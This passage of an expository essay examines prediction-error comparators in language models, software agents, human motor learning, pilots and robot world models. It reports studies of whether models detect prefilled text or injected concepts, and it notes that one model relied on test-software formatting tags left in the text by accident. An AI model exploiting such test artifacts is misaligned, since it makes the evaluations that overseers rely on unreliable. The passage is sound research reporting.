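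The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict, not continuously as it writes. Balance is very different, because a comparison made only on request would come too late.

These results are strong evidence that the verdict depends on whether the answer matches something stored at the user's tokens. G. and Lindsey interpret what is stored as the model's intention. A simpler reading is that the model compares the answer with its record of the question. After the first kind of swap, the record indicates a request for haggis and the answer is about something else, so any careful reader would find the answer odd.

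The model detected the haggis prefill before any swap, even though haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. This counts against the simpler reading, and a stored plan to discuss some other food would explain it. Llama seems to settle on a topic early. In 50 answers to each open prompt, its topics varied much less than those of the base model, the version not yet trained to be an assistant. But the prefills were also abrupt openings such as "Haggis is", and the model could have detected them for that reason. A cleaner test would swap the stored values of two open prompts that name no topic but lead the model to plan different topics.

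Intention and output can be separated more clearly in much simpler systems. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes small agents that learn to communicate with tokens and receive an echo of each token they send. The researchers replaced the token an agent was about to send with a random one, and the echo returned the replacement. An agent that compared the echo with the token it sent would have found no error. Yet the replacement triggered the same error response as a false echo of a correctly sent token, so the agents must have been comparing the echo with the token they intended to send. They did not repair the message. After a replacement, they later sent the intended token in 5% of episodes and the replacement in 39%, while chance would have given 14% for each.

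### Surprise as a running residual

G. and Lindsey also found a signal in Llama that operates without anyone asking for a verdict. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. Entropy, H, is the average surprise expected before the token is known. If three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 using natural logarithms. If the most likely token appears, its surprise is 0.69, a little less than expected. A prefilled token with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.91.

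The researchers used the ratio (S − H) / H, which resembles the scaled residual in the leaning example. It is about −0.3 for the likely token and 5.6 for the prefilled one. After a surprising token, the entropy of the next prediction tended to rise roughly in proportion to this ratio. G. and Lindsey also found activations that tracked surprise. When they pushed these activations towards higher surprise, the entropy of the model's predictions rose, and it fell when they pushed towards lower surprise.

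This signal separates a model's own writing from other text fairly well. Five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show it.

The surprise signal is the closest thing in these experiments to a comparator that is always on, but like the response of the fastigial neurons to a loaded head, it doesn't show which direction a correction should take. It also seems to play no part in the verdict about prefilling. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into the part along the activations for surprise and entropy, and the rest. Applying the first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while applying the rest alone reproduced the full effect.

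### How often models notice

An intervention can show that a mechanism exists without showing how reliably it works. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models recognise text they did not write. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether independent or big-budget games are better, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. They then prefilled the model's response with text favouring the other answer.

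When asked whether someone had inserted the text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills, depending on their position. It never disowned its own text. With more explicit instructions and room to reason, it detected up to 95% of prefills in its reasoning, but warning models in advance also caused more false alarms.

Noticing a prefill and correcting it were largely separate. When the researchers prefilled the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 detected the prefill but followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without reporting the prefill. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting a prefill and resisting it was only 0.08. The second premise of the argument from posture requires the residual to drive a correction, but here detection and correction often occurred separately.

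Models can also detect a prefill without any stored intention. When another model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, which suggests that they were responding to an unfamiliar style. On records of software tasks, some models were more likely to accept work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 also used hidden formatting tags that the test software had accidentally left in the text, and removing them changed its answers. It distinguished its own work from others' well on software tasks but hardly better than chance on ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

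Models also rarely apply the check unprompted. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Several models could pick out the replaced turns at rates well above chance when asked. When they only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Researchers also dispute whether models that notice an injected concept are monitoring themselves at all. Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named such a concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Researchers have since reproduced the detection in models with published weights. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it was storing the keys and values of the first turn. The model could still detect the concept after the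 injection ended, so a trace of it remained in the stored keys and values.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models did not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites further evidence that models can detect an anomaly but often make up which concept caused it.

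This objection is weaker against the prefill experiment, where injecting a concept made the model less likely to disown the forced word only if the concept matched that word. A detector of general strangeness would have responded to unrelated concepts too. Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard than the argument from posture requires. They count a model as introspecting only if it represents facts about its own representations, so a simple threshold on the size of the activations would not qualify, even if it detected every injection. The argument from posture only requires a comparator that produces a useful difference signal.

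### Agents that predict the result of an action

An agent that works through text can state its prediction in words before it acts. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models as world models that predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, for example by predicting the output of a terminal command or the next screen of a phone app.

The team then tested whether learning to predict also improved acting. They trained an existing model with 35 billion parameters only to predict the next response, one step at a time and without tools. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

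To find out why, the researchers examined the model's written reasoning from these tasks and compared its predictions of what would happen next with the terminal's actual responses. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it.

In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to the list's address as "User unknown". Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so adding a new route would be enough. It kept trying routing changes until time ran out. After the training, the model correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first. It added the list's addresses to the table of valid recipients, and the task succeeded.

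The Qwen Team regard this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better performance, but the same training could have improved both separately. The percentages also cover only turns with an explicit prediction, which a model may produce mostly when its confidence is fairly high or mostly when the task is hard.

More importantly for the argument from posture, the researchers, not the agent, made the comparison. In the mail example, the model used its forecast to choose a plan. An agent that treated every mismatch as an error would still have raised an alarm on more than a fifth of these turns, and some of those alarms would have been due only to a wrong forecast.

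The quality of such forecasts also depends on the environment. On the team's benchmark, which rates predicted responses from 0 to 100, the best model scored 68.5 for software engineering tools but only 37.8 for web searches, so a residual would be much harder to interpret for a search than for a code edit.

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, make the gap between prediction and result part of the training. Their agent designs molecules. Before it sends a candidate to the program that measures its properties, it must write down the five values and the overall score that it expects. The reward for each candidate is

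r = (1 − α)s + α(1 − D),

where s is the measured score, D is the gap between predicted and measured values, and α sets how much the prediction counts. Suppose α is 0.2. A molecule with a score of 0.80 and a gap of 0.50 earns 0.74. One with a score of 0.75 and a gap of 0.10 earns 0.78. The agent therefore gets more credit for the slightly worse molecule because it predicted the result better. This could encourage it to prefer predictable molecules, although the system keeps a separate record of the best scores, so it does not lose a good molecule that surprised it.

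Li and colleagues tested what prediction adds by giving each version of the system 3,000 evaluations and recording the score of the best molecule, averaged over five runs. An agent built on a model with 8 billion parameters scored 4.07 without predictions and 4.33 with them. Neither version had any extra training, so the improvement came from stating a prediction and then receiving the result. Adding reinforcement learning, with the gap between prediction and result included in the reward, raised the score to 4.39. This last gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.1, so the experiment supports stating predictions more strongly than it supports rewarding their accuracy.

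Predictions did not always help. When an older model proposed molecules in a single round without tools, its best score was slightly lower with predictions than without. But in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the full system succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% without predictions. In all these tests, the same model chooses the action and predicts its result, so a mistaken belief can affect both.

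### Noticing errors during a task

Most agents do not have to state predictions and get no reward for accurate ones, but they still see what their actions do. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often such agents corrected their own errors. They collected 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The study counted an error as recovered if later steps removed it without outside help.

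| Model running the agent | Tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

Overall, the agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The desktop and web agents used different models and software, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the two kinds of task. All four models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. On tasks where both made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was about 21 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so current agents may do better still.

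Recovery was usually quick. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. In one record, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the code for Seattle there. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that.

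When the agents visibly recognised an error, they typically did so about one step after making it. But Duan and colleagues measured this delay only for errors that the agents went on to fix, so it doesn't show how long other errors went unnoticed. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, there was no visible sign of recognition. An agent can remove an error without any comparator, just by carrying on with the task. For example, an agent that kept switching between two product pages might eventually buy the right product without ever remarking on the wasted steps.

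Even when the agent visibly recognizes an error, the study does not show what the agent compared. It may have predicted the next screen and found a different one, or it may have seen that the current screen did not lead toward the goal. The second check needs a goal but no forward model. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether the agent notices errors that lead to a reasonable screen, but not the one the action should have produced.

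Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some errors and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Part of the difference may arise because agents are more likely both to recover and to finish when a task is easier. Nearly half of all errors remained when the record ended, so the agents were far less reliable than the second premise requires.

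Some errors leave a trace inside the model before the agent acts. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent. In about a third of its 2,071 actions, the agent tried to use part of a page that did not exist, such as a search box on a page that had none. These actions often reflected a sensible plan that didn't suit the page.

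A simple classifier using the activations at the end of the prompt scored an upcoming invented action higher than an upcoming valid one 80% of the time, yet the agent still went ahead with the invented actions. Shifting the activations in the direction the classifier had learned corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Much of this effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions, and the researchers found no small set of components that accounted for the error.

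## How a wrong forward model misleads the correction

The fifth premise requires a calibrated forward model, or at least a way to detect miscalibration. The comparator can't provide this, because it subtracts correctly whether or not the model is right.

### When the prediction is off

Suppose the person again commands a lean of 10 degrees, with the same variances and alarm threshold as before, but their muscles are tired. The body leans only 6 degrees, while the forward model still predicts 10. With nobody pushing, the residual averages 6 − 10 = −4 degrees, the same as if someone had pushed a rested person backwards by 4 degrees. The alarm should go off in 1% of undisturbed readings, but it now goes off in about 60% of them.

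Suppose next that somebody leans on the tired person's back, pushing them forward by 4 degrees. The push makes up for the weak muscles, so the body reaches 10 degrees, as predicted. The residual therefore averages zero, and the push goes undetected.

| Lean that the muscles produce | Push | Actual lean | Average residual | Readings that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | None | 10° | 0° | 1% |
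| 10° | 4° forward | 14° | 4° | 60% |
| 6° | None | 6° | −4° | 60% |
| 6° | 4° forward | 10° | 0° | 1% |

Cancelling the alarm can do harm even though the body is exactly where the tired person meant it to be, because part of the lean depends on the other person. If the other person steps away, the body falls back to 6 degrees, and the tired person has had no warning that their muscles were weak.

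The false alarm leads to a partly useful correction. With a gain of 0.5, the estimated lean is 8 degrees, so a controller set to hold a 10-degree lean commands 2 more degrees. If tired muscles deliver 60% of every command, the body moves 1.2 degrees in the right direction. A model that gets the direction wrong does more harm, as with von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly, which turned further with every correction because its head was upside down.

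Telling weak muscles from a push takes a series of leans, because a single reading could come from either. Pushes vary, while weak muscles fall short every time, and by more on larger leans. A 5-degree command would leave an average residual of −2 degrees, and a 20-degree command would leave −8. An agent that finds this pattern should change its forward model.

But changing the model too readily creates a new fault. Suppose somebody pushes a rested person to 14 degrees, and the person's brain moves its prediction halfway towards that result, from 10 degrees to 12. If nobody pushes during the next lean, the residual will average −2 degrees.

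### When the uncertainty is off

A forward model can also predict the lean correctly on average while the agent's settings misstate how far the residual normally scatters. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds 2.58 times its expected spread, so a wrong variance moves the threshold:

| Variance in the settings | Smallest residual that sets off the alarm | False alarms per reading | Chance that one reading catches the 4-degree push |
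|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too small) | 1.8° | 20% | 94% |
| 2 (correct) | 3.6° | 1% | 60% |
| 8 (too large) | 7.3° | Under 0.0001% | 1% |

At 100 readings a second, the smallest setting would produce about 20 false alarms every second, which a designer could hardly miss. The largest setting is more dangerous because the alarm almost never goes off, so a faulty system looks the same as one with nothing wrong.

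If the settings misstate the variances of the prediction and the sensor by the same factor, the gain stays at 0.5 and the estimate of the lean doesn't suffer, but it does if only the prediction's variance is wrong. If the settings put that variance at 1/9 instead of 1, the forward model is overconfident and the gain falls to 0.1. After a push to 14 degrees, the estimate then moves only from 10 to 10.4. The scaled residual is also about 3.8 instead of 2.83, so the alarm goes off more easily even though the correction is weaker.

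### Stepping onto a surface that no longer moves

Many people stumble when they step onto a broken escalator, even though they can see it has stopped. Bunday, Ellmers and colleagues (2024) recreated this effect in *Dissociated cerebellar contributions to feedforward gait adaptation* to find out which parts of it depend on the cerebellum.

Researchers reversed a treadmill so that its belt carried people forward, like a moving walkway. Participants took two steps on a fixed platform and stepped onto the belt with their third. They did this 10 times with the belt still, 15 times with it moving and 10 more times with it still. Before the final 10, the researchers told them clearly that the belt would not move again, and taped it down.

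A forward-moving belt carries the feet ahead of the body and tips people backwards, so participants learn to approach it faster and throw the trunk forward as they step on. On a still belt, the same movements tip them forwards. The researchers set the belt 40% faster than each participant's own walking speed to make the disturbance comparable between people.

Twelve healthy people and eight patients took part. The patients had unsteady walking and a downward-beating flicker of the eyes, a combination that points to damage in the parts of the cerebellum that work most closely with the inner ear. The table compares the first still trial after training with the trials before it:

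| | Healthy participants | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 0.10 m/s faster (16%) | 0.03 m/s faster (6%), not significant |
| Forward overshoot of the trunk | 16.4 cm more | 7.4 cm more |
| Calf-muscle burst that brakes the body | Clearly larger | Weaker and later than in healthy people, no significant increase |

The patients therefore lacked the faster approach and the braking burst but kept the trunk movement. Their extra overshoot looked smaller than the healthy participants', but the difference was not significant.

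Bunday and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people learn each part. To approach faster, people must make a prediction before their foot touches the belt. They first move their trunk in reaction to losing balance, and later do so in advance. The researchers suggest that areas outside the cerebellum can learn to trigger such a reaction.

The patients' approach speed also rose over the 15 moving trials, but hardly any of the increase remained once the belt had stopped. Another possible explanation is that they sped up deliberately and dropped the change when the reason for it disappeared. The study did not test this. It also can't link the missing parts to one region of the cerebellum, because the patients' brain scans showed shrinkage in different places, and three of the eight patients had scans that looked normal for their age.

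The healthy participants sped up before they touched the belt, so no residual from that step could have caused the mistake. The mistake came from a prediction that had been correct a minute earlier, and telling them that the belt was still did not remove it. The patients largely avoided this mistake, but they walked worse in general. In a test on a narrow path, they put 51% of their steps outside the lines, compared with 2% for the healthy group.

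### How long the wrong prediction lasts

Healthy people usually correct the prediction after one bad step. Ellmers, Durkin and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of postural threat-induced anxiety on locomotor learning and updating*, tested whether fear makes the wrong prediction last longer. Their 28 young participants wore virtual-reality headsets and stepped onto a similar walkway. When the walkway was moving, half of them saw it carrying them towards a 25-metre drop. Everyone saw a ground-level scene when it was still.

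In the group that had trained at ground level, the extra trunk overshoot fell from about 13 centimetres on the first still trial to 3 on the second. In the group that had trained above the drop, it fell only from about 13 to 10. Seven of the 14 people in this group had to take an extra step on the first trial to avoid falling. Unlike the ground-level group, this group also tensed the braking muscle in the calf before the foot landed.

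In a second experiment with 28 new people, Ellmers and colleagues showed participants the drop only after the walkway had stopped for good. The wrong prediction did not last longer than usual. It seems to have persisted in the first experiment because people were afraid while learning it, not because they were afraid while unlearning it.

These results are also relevant to the second premise. The residual from the first step onto a still walkway can correct the prediction for the next step, but it comes too late to prevent the first stumble, which any onlooker can see.

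### The odd feeling of a stopped escalator

*Odd Sensation Induced by Moving-Phantom which Triggers Subconscious Motor Program* (Fukui, Kimura and colleagues, 2009) used a real escalator to test a habit that people had built up over years. It compared people stepping onto a moving escalator, the same escalator when it had stopped, and wooden stairs with the same uneven step heights.

Participants approached the stopped escalator at the same speed and with the same posture as they approached the stairs. After they stepped on, their bodies swayed forward and slowed down. The next foot came down as if the step were rising to meet it, and they had to lower it further at the last moment. They also reported an odd sensation, which they hardly felt on the stairs. The sensation weakened over three tries.

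In the treadmill experiments, the wrong prediction also changed how people approached the treadmill. On the real escalator, people approached according to what they knew, but the old habit took over once they made contact. A person or machine can therefore have the right information and still use the wrong prediction later in the same movement.

In *Lack of motor prediction, rather than perceptual conflict, evokes an odd sensation*, Gomi, Sakurada and Fukui (2014) investigated where the feeling comes from. They built a short flight of escalator steps that never moved and covered it to look like ordinary stairs. None of the 56 participants reported an odd sensation over 20 climbs. When the researchers uncovered the steps and handrails, 48 participants felt it immediately, and their bodies tilted further forward as they climbed. Both effects faded with practice. The eight who felt nothing odd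 did not tilt further forward on average.

One explanation is that the feeling comes from a conflict between knowing the escalator has stopped and expecting it to move. To test this, Gomi and colleagues used moving dot patterns to make people sway by reflex. The sway produced a similar feeling, although it did not come from the escalator habit. They conclude that the feeling arises because the brain changes posture without predicting the sensory result. The person's own movement then leaves a residual, as if something else had caused the movement. The monkeys' neurons responded in a comparable way when a load first slowed their heads.

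### A correct plan that drifts off target

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, found that automatic correction can spoil a plan that already works. Participants moved a cursor on a screen by turning one wrist. Eight circles surrounded the starting point, 45 degrees apart, and one lit up as the target. The researchers then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. After participants in one group had missed widely twice, the researchers told them about the rotation and instructed them to counter it by aiming at the next circle clockwise.

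The plan immediately cut errors almost to zero. But as the participants continued, the cursor drifted clockwise from the target towards the circle they were aiming at. All of them found this frustrating, and none understood what was happening.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift by a forward model that did not yet account for the rotation. It predicted that the cursor would go to the circle at which the person aimed, but the cursor went to the target, 45 degrees away. The residual was therefore 45 degrees, even though the person had done the task perfectly. Unconscious adaptation reduced the residual by turning the hand further clockwise. When the adaptation reached 10 degrees, for example, the residual was down to 35 degrees, but the cursor missed the target by 10.

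Either the plan or the adaptation alone would have been a reasonable response to the rotation, but together they overcorrected for it, so performance got worse as the forward model became more accurate.

Two further tests support this explanation. When participants gave up the plan and aimed straight at the target with the rotation still on, they missed by an average of 19 degrees instead of 45, so they had adapted to part of the rotation. When they practised aiming at the neighbouring circle without any rotation, they could stop doing so within one movement, so a deliberate change of aim leaves no after-effect of its own.

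Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, ran a longer version with 320 movements under the rotation and ten people in each of three groups. They varied how clearly participants could see where they were supposed to aim:

| Circles that marked where to aim | Largest drift | Error at the end | After-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
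| Visible until the hand moved | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Never shown during the rotation | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

A visible circle seems to give the brain a precise expected position for the cursor. Without the circle, the expected position is vague, and the residual causes less adaptation.

In a standard model of this learning, adaptation changes from one movement to the next by the rule

next x = a × x + b × e,

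where x is the adaptation so far, e is the error that drives it, a is the share of the adaptation that lasts until the next movement, and b is the share of the error that the person learns from. If e is the rotation r minus x, adaptation levels off at p × r, where p = b / (1 − a + b). With no forgetting, a is 1 and the drift continues to the full 45 degrees. The values that Taylor and Ivry estimated, 0.991 for a and 0.012 for b, give a limit of about 26 degrees.

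The largest average drift was well below that, and the group with permanent circles eventually returned to the target. Taylor and Ivry conclude that people noticed they were missing the target and changed their aim. In their model, people adapt unconsciously to the gap between cursor and aim, and change their plan in response to the gap between cursor and target.

By the end, this group missed by 0.3 degrees on average. Yet when the researchers switched off the rotation and told them to reach straight for the target, they missed by 19.2 degrees. The change of aim had hidden the adaptation, just as the push in the leaning example hid the weak muscles, so a system's accurate performance doesn't show that each of its parts is accurate.

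The drift does not appear in every experiment. In *Imprecise perception of hand position during early motor adaptation* (2024), participants also aimed away from the target to offset a rotation, and they did so in cycles of four reaches. Their error was largest on the first reach, at about 2.5 degrees, and then shrank. Four reaches may have been too few for the drift to appear, since Taylor and Ivry's group with permanent circles took about 64 reaches to show its largest drift.

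### Which error drives the drift

Researchers still disagree about which error causes unconscious adaptation. Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute it to the sensory prediction error, the gap between where the person aims and where the cursor goes. It could also be the target error, the gap between the cursor and the target.

The two accounts predict different effects of a conscious plan. If a person deliberately aims s degrees away from the target, the sensory prediction error is r − x, but the target error is r − x − s. Adaptation therefore levels off at p × r if sensory prediction errors drive it, and at p × (r − s) if target errors do. With a rotation of 40 degrees and a p of 0.5, sensory prediction errors would produce 20 degrees of adaptation with or without a plan. Target errors would also produce 20 degrees without a plan, but only 5 if the person aims 30 degrees away.

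Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* that target errors often matter most for unconscious adaptation. They reanalysed an experiment in which unconscious adaptation stayed at about 10 degrees whether the rotation was 20, 40 or 60 degrees. Participants' deliberate changes of aim had grown almost as fast as the rotation, which left a nearly constant error for unconscious adaptation to reduce. In a new experiment with 37 people, they increased the rotation in steps of 15 degrees. Deliberate aiming then grew more slowly, and unconscious adaptation increased with the rotation.

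Target error alone can't explain the drift, because the plan removed that error at the start. Albert and colleagues suggest that the circle at which people aim acts as a second target. The gap between that circle and the cursor is the same size as the sensory prediction error, so the original experiment can't show which of the two errors causes the drift. Taylor and Ivry's finding that drift nearly disappears without the circles fits both explanations.

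Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether missing a target contributes to unconscious learning. *Limb-related sensory prediction errors and task-related performance errors facilitate human sensorimotor learning* (2024) reports that only sensory prediction errors led to unconscious learning. Missing the target made people change their aim until the researchers told them to stop. But a 2023 review, *Bridging event-related potentials with behavioral studies in motor learning*, describes an experiment in which moving the target during the reach caused or prevented a miss. Unconscious learning improved only when people missed.

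In *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) offer a third account, based on where people feel their hand to be. In the experiments they discuss, the cursor always moves at a fixed angle from the target, whatever the hand does. Participants know this and try to ignore the cursor, but their reaches still shift by 15 to 25 degrees. Tsay and colleagues propose that seeing the cursor shifts the felt position of the hand towards it, and that the brain adjusts the reach until the hand feels on target. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

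*Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain the drift without a second target. The cursor pulls the felt position of the hand away from the circle the person is aiming at, and adaptation reduces that gap.

Measuring the two kinds of learning separately has not settled how they interact. Chen and Taylor (2026), in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, tested 58 people with a 45-degree rotation. Those who relied more on a deliberate plan showed less unconscious adaptation, but the plan and the adaptation did not add up to the total change in their reaches. This trade-off could mean that both processes learn from the same error, or that the plan makes up for whatever unconscious adaptation leaves uncorrected.

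The accounts differ on the error but agree that people can adapt automatically in a way that works against their own goal. This is enough to cast doubt on the fifth premise. Even when a person knows exactly how the world has changed, that knowledge may not reach the process that makes the correction.

### When success takes over from the sensory error

People can also learn from whether an action succeeded. The difference between expected and actual success is the reward prediction error. In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (2011), Izawa and Shadmehr studied when people rely on this error instead of the sensory prediction error.

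Participants reached through a target while a screen hid their arm. The researchers rotated the cursor's path by one more degree every 40 trials, up to 8 degrees. One group saw the cursor throughout each reach, another saw it only briefly at the end, and a third never saw it. Everyone saw the target explode when they hit it. All three groups changed the direction of their reaches by roughly 7.5 degrees.

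To test whether participants' predictions had changed too, the researchers asked them to point with the left hand to where the right hand had just been. People who had seen the whole path pointed 8.8 degrees further to one side than before the training. People who had seen only hits and misses showed no significant shift, and those who had seen only the end of the path were in between.

Izawa and Shadmehr explain this with a Kalman filter. As visual feedback gets noisier, the gain falls, so sensory prediction errors change the estimate less and learning depends more on reward prediction errors. They fitted a model with both kinds of learning to each person's reaches. With the cursor always visible, sensory errors accounted for 7.8 degrees of the change and reward errors for 0.3. With the cursor visible only at the end, the figures were 4.5 and 3.3 degrees. These figures depend on the model,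 but the pointing test supports them independently, though its groups had only seven to 11 people each.

The group without a cursor, which learned from success, hit the target in 76% of trials and varied its reaches more than the group that saw the whole path, which hit the target in more than 95%. Izawa and Shadmehr interpret the extra variation as a search for movements that work. They also predict that patients with cerebellar damage could adapt by learning from success if researchers gave them suitable rewards.

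Success-only learning corrects the action but leaves the forward model unchanged, so a comparator that used the model would still give misleading residuals. Learning from the cursor did change the model, but it also made people misjudge their hand's position by almost 9 degrees. Their predictions now matched the display, which showed the hand in the wrong place.

### Level flight that is not level

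Pilots in cloud can have the same problem with their whole body, because the signal from the semicircular canals fades and the otolith organs respond the same way to tilt and acceleration. Britton and Arshad (2019), in *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception*, report that the canal signal falls to about 37% of its peak within 3 to 7 seconds of steady turning. The brain prolongs this signal, so the sense of turning lasts three to four times as long, but it still fades.

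An aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second and turning by 3 degrees per second banks at about 18 degrees in a coordinated turn. The combined pull of gravity and the turn presses the pilot straight down into the seat, so the otolith organs give the same signal as in level flight, apart from a slightly stronger pull. If the sense of turning falls to 37% of its initial strength in 15 seconds, less than 2% is left after a minute, and a pilot who cannot see the horizon feels level.

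If the aeroplane drifted into the turn slowly enough, the pilot may never have felt it begin. They did not command a turn, so they expect to be level, and they also feel level. The residual is therefore close to zero even though the aeroplane is turning and may be losing height.

Correcting the bank then produces a false signal of a turn in the opposite direction, because the fluid in the canals keeps moving after the aeroplane stops turning. A pilot who responds to that signal rolls back into the original turn, which feels level again.

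Paying closer attention to these sensations doesn't help, because the expected and perceived postures already agree. The pilot needs a measurement from outside the body. An attitude indicator shows the angle of the wings against an artificial horizon, and pilots learn to follow it even when it contradicts what they feel. Because it can also fail, they check it against the compass, the altimeter and a turn indicator.

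## Wrong forward models in learned agents and how to recalibrate them

Like the pilot in cloud, a learned agent can have a prediction and an observation that agree although both are wrong. But engineers can return an agent to an earlier moment, which is impossible with a pilot, then change one action or one piece of evidence and record what it does differently. Such experiments have revealed several ways an agent's residual can mislead.

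### Small errors from a poor model

A world model can have a small residual because it discards information. Many world models predict features instead of pixels, and learn the encoder that computes those features together with the predictor. If the encoder gives every image the same features, the predictor is always right and the residual is always zero, whatever the agent does.

The experiments in *Action-Consequence Alignment* include a model trained only to reduce its prediction error. It reached its goals about as often as random actions did, probably because its features had collapsed. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the model succeeded 11% of the time and random actions 14%. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the rates were 2% for the model and 3% for random actions. CheckVLA avoids this collapse because its encoder is frozen.

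A model that avoids collapse can still have a subtler fault, which is that it makes little use of the action. It can still predict the next image well, because consecutive camera images look much alike and recorded data tend to repeat the same movements. Its residuals on recorded movements are therefore small, but a planner has to use the model to compare movements that are not in the data.

Suppose a robot's joint turns by the angle commanded, but the world model predicts only 80% of it. After a command of 10 degrees, the model predicts 8 and the joint turns 10, an error of 2 degrees. The model would have predicted 10 for a command of 12.5 degrees, so according to the model, 12.5 fits the result better than the command actually given. A planner using this model to turn the joint 10 degrees would command 12.5 and overshoot.

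The researchers searched for such cases in two kinds of world model, LeWorldModel and SMWM, on four simulated tasks. For each of 10,000 recorded movements per task, they changed the action slightly in the direction that lowered the prediction error fastest. An imperfect model will usually have a better-fitting alternative very close to the recorded action, as in the example, but the researchers often still found one when they made the change five times larger. They then carried out 1,000 of these alternative actions in the simulator for each model, task and size of change. On average, the results differed from the recorded outcome, and larger changes led to larger differences.

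Their remedy adds a penalty during training. For each recorded movement, the program finds a nearby alternative and compares the two errors:

penalty = max(0, average of [E(recorded action) − E(alternative)]),

where E is the squared prediction error and the average covers a batch of training examples. In the example, E is 4 for the real command and 0 for the alternative, a difference of 4. The method needs no extra data and no second model, only one more calculation of how the error changes with the action. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks that succeeded:

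| Task | LeWorldModel | With the penalty | SMWM | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (finding a doorway), strict rules | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Reacher | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Push-T | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Moving a cube, strict rules | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

Every result improved, but the gains on Push-T are about as large as the spread between runs with different planner seeds. Those runs all used the same trained network, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the network were retrained.

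The largest gain came when the agent had to plan once and carry out the whole plan without making new observations. In this setting, SMWM's success rate on the strict TwoRoom task rose from 25.8% to 67.2%, while LeWorldModel's rose only from 37.0% to 39.6%. An agent that replans can use new observations to make up for a faulty model, which also makes the fault harder to notice.

The penalty does not guarantee a sound model. A model that ignored actions completely would have the same error for the recorded action and the alternative, so its penalty would be zero.

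### Errors that the policy and the predictor share

Suppose a robot is clearing a shelf, and its encoder doesn't register transparent glass. The policy swings the arm through the space where a glass stands. The world model uses the same encoder, so the glass is missing from both the features it predicts and the features encoded from the next image. The residual, which is the difference between the two, is zero even though the arm has knocked the glass to the floor.

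Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this common-mode failure in their review *Towards Safe World Models*, and trace it to shared features and shared training data. They also point out that a model can keep everything it needs to predict its reward and still lose a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. If the robot's reward depended only on the boxes it moved, training would not push the encoder to register the glass.

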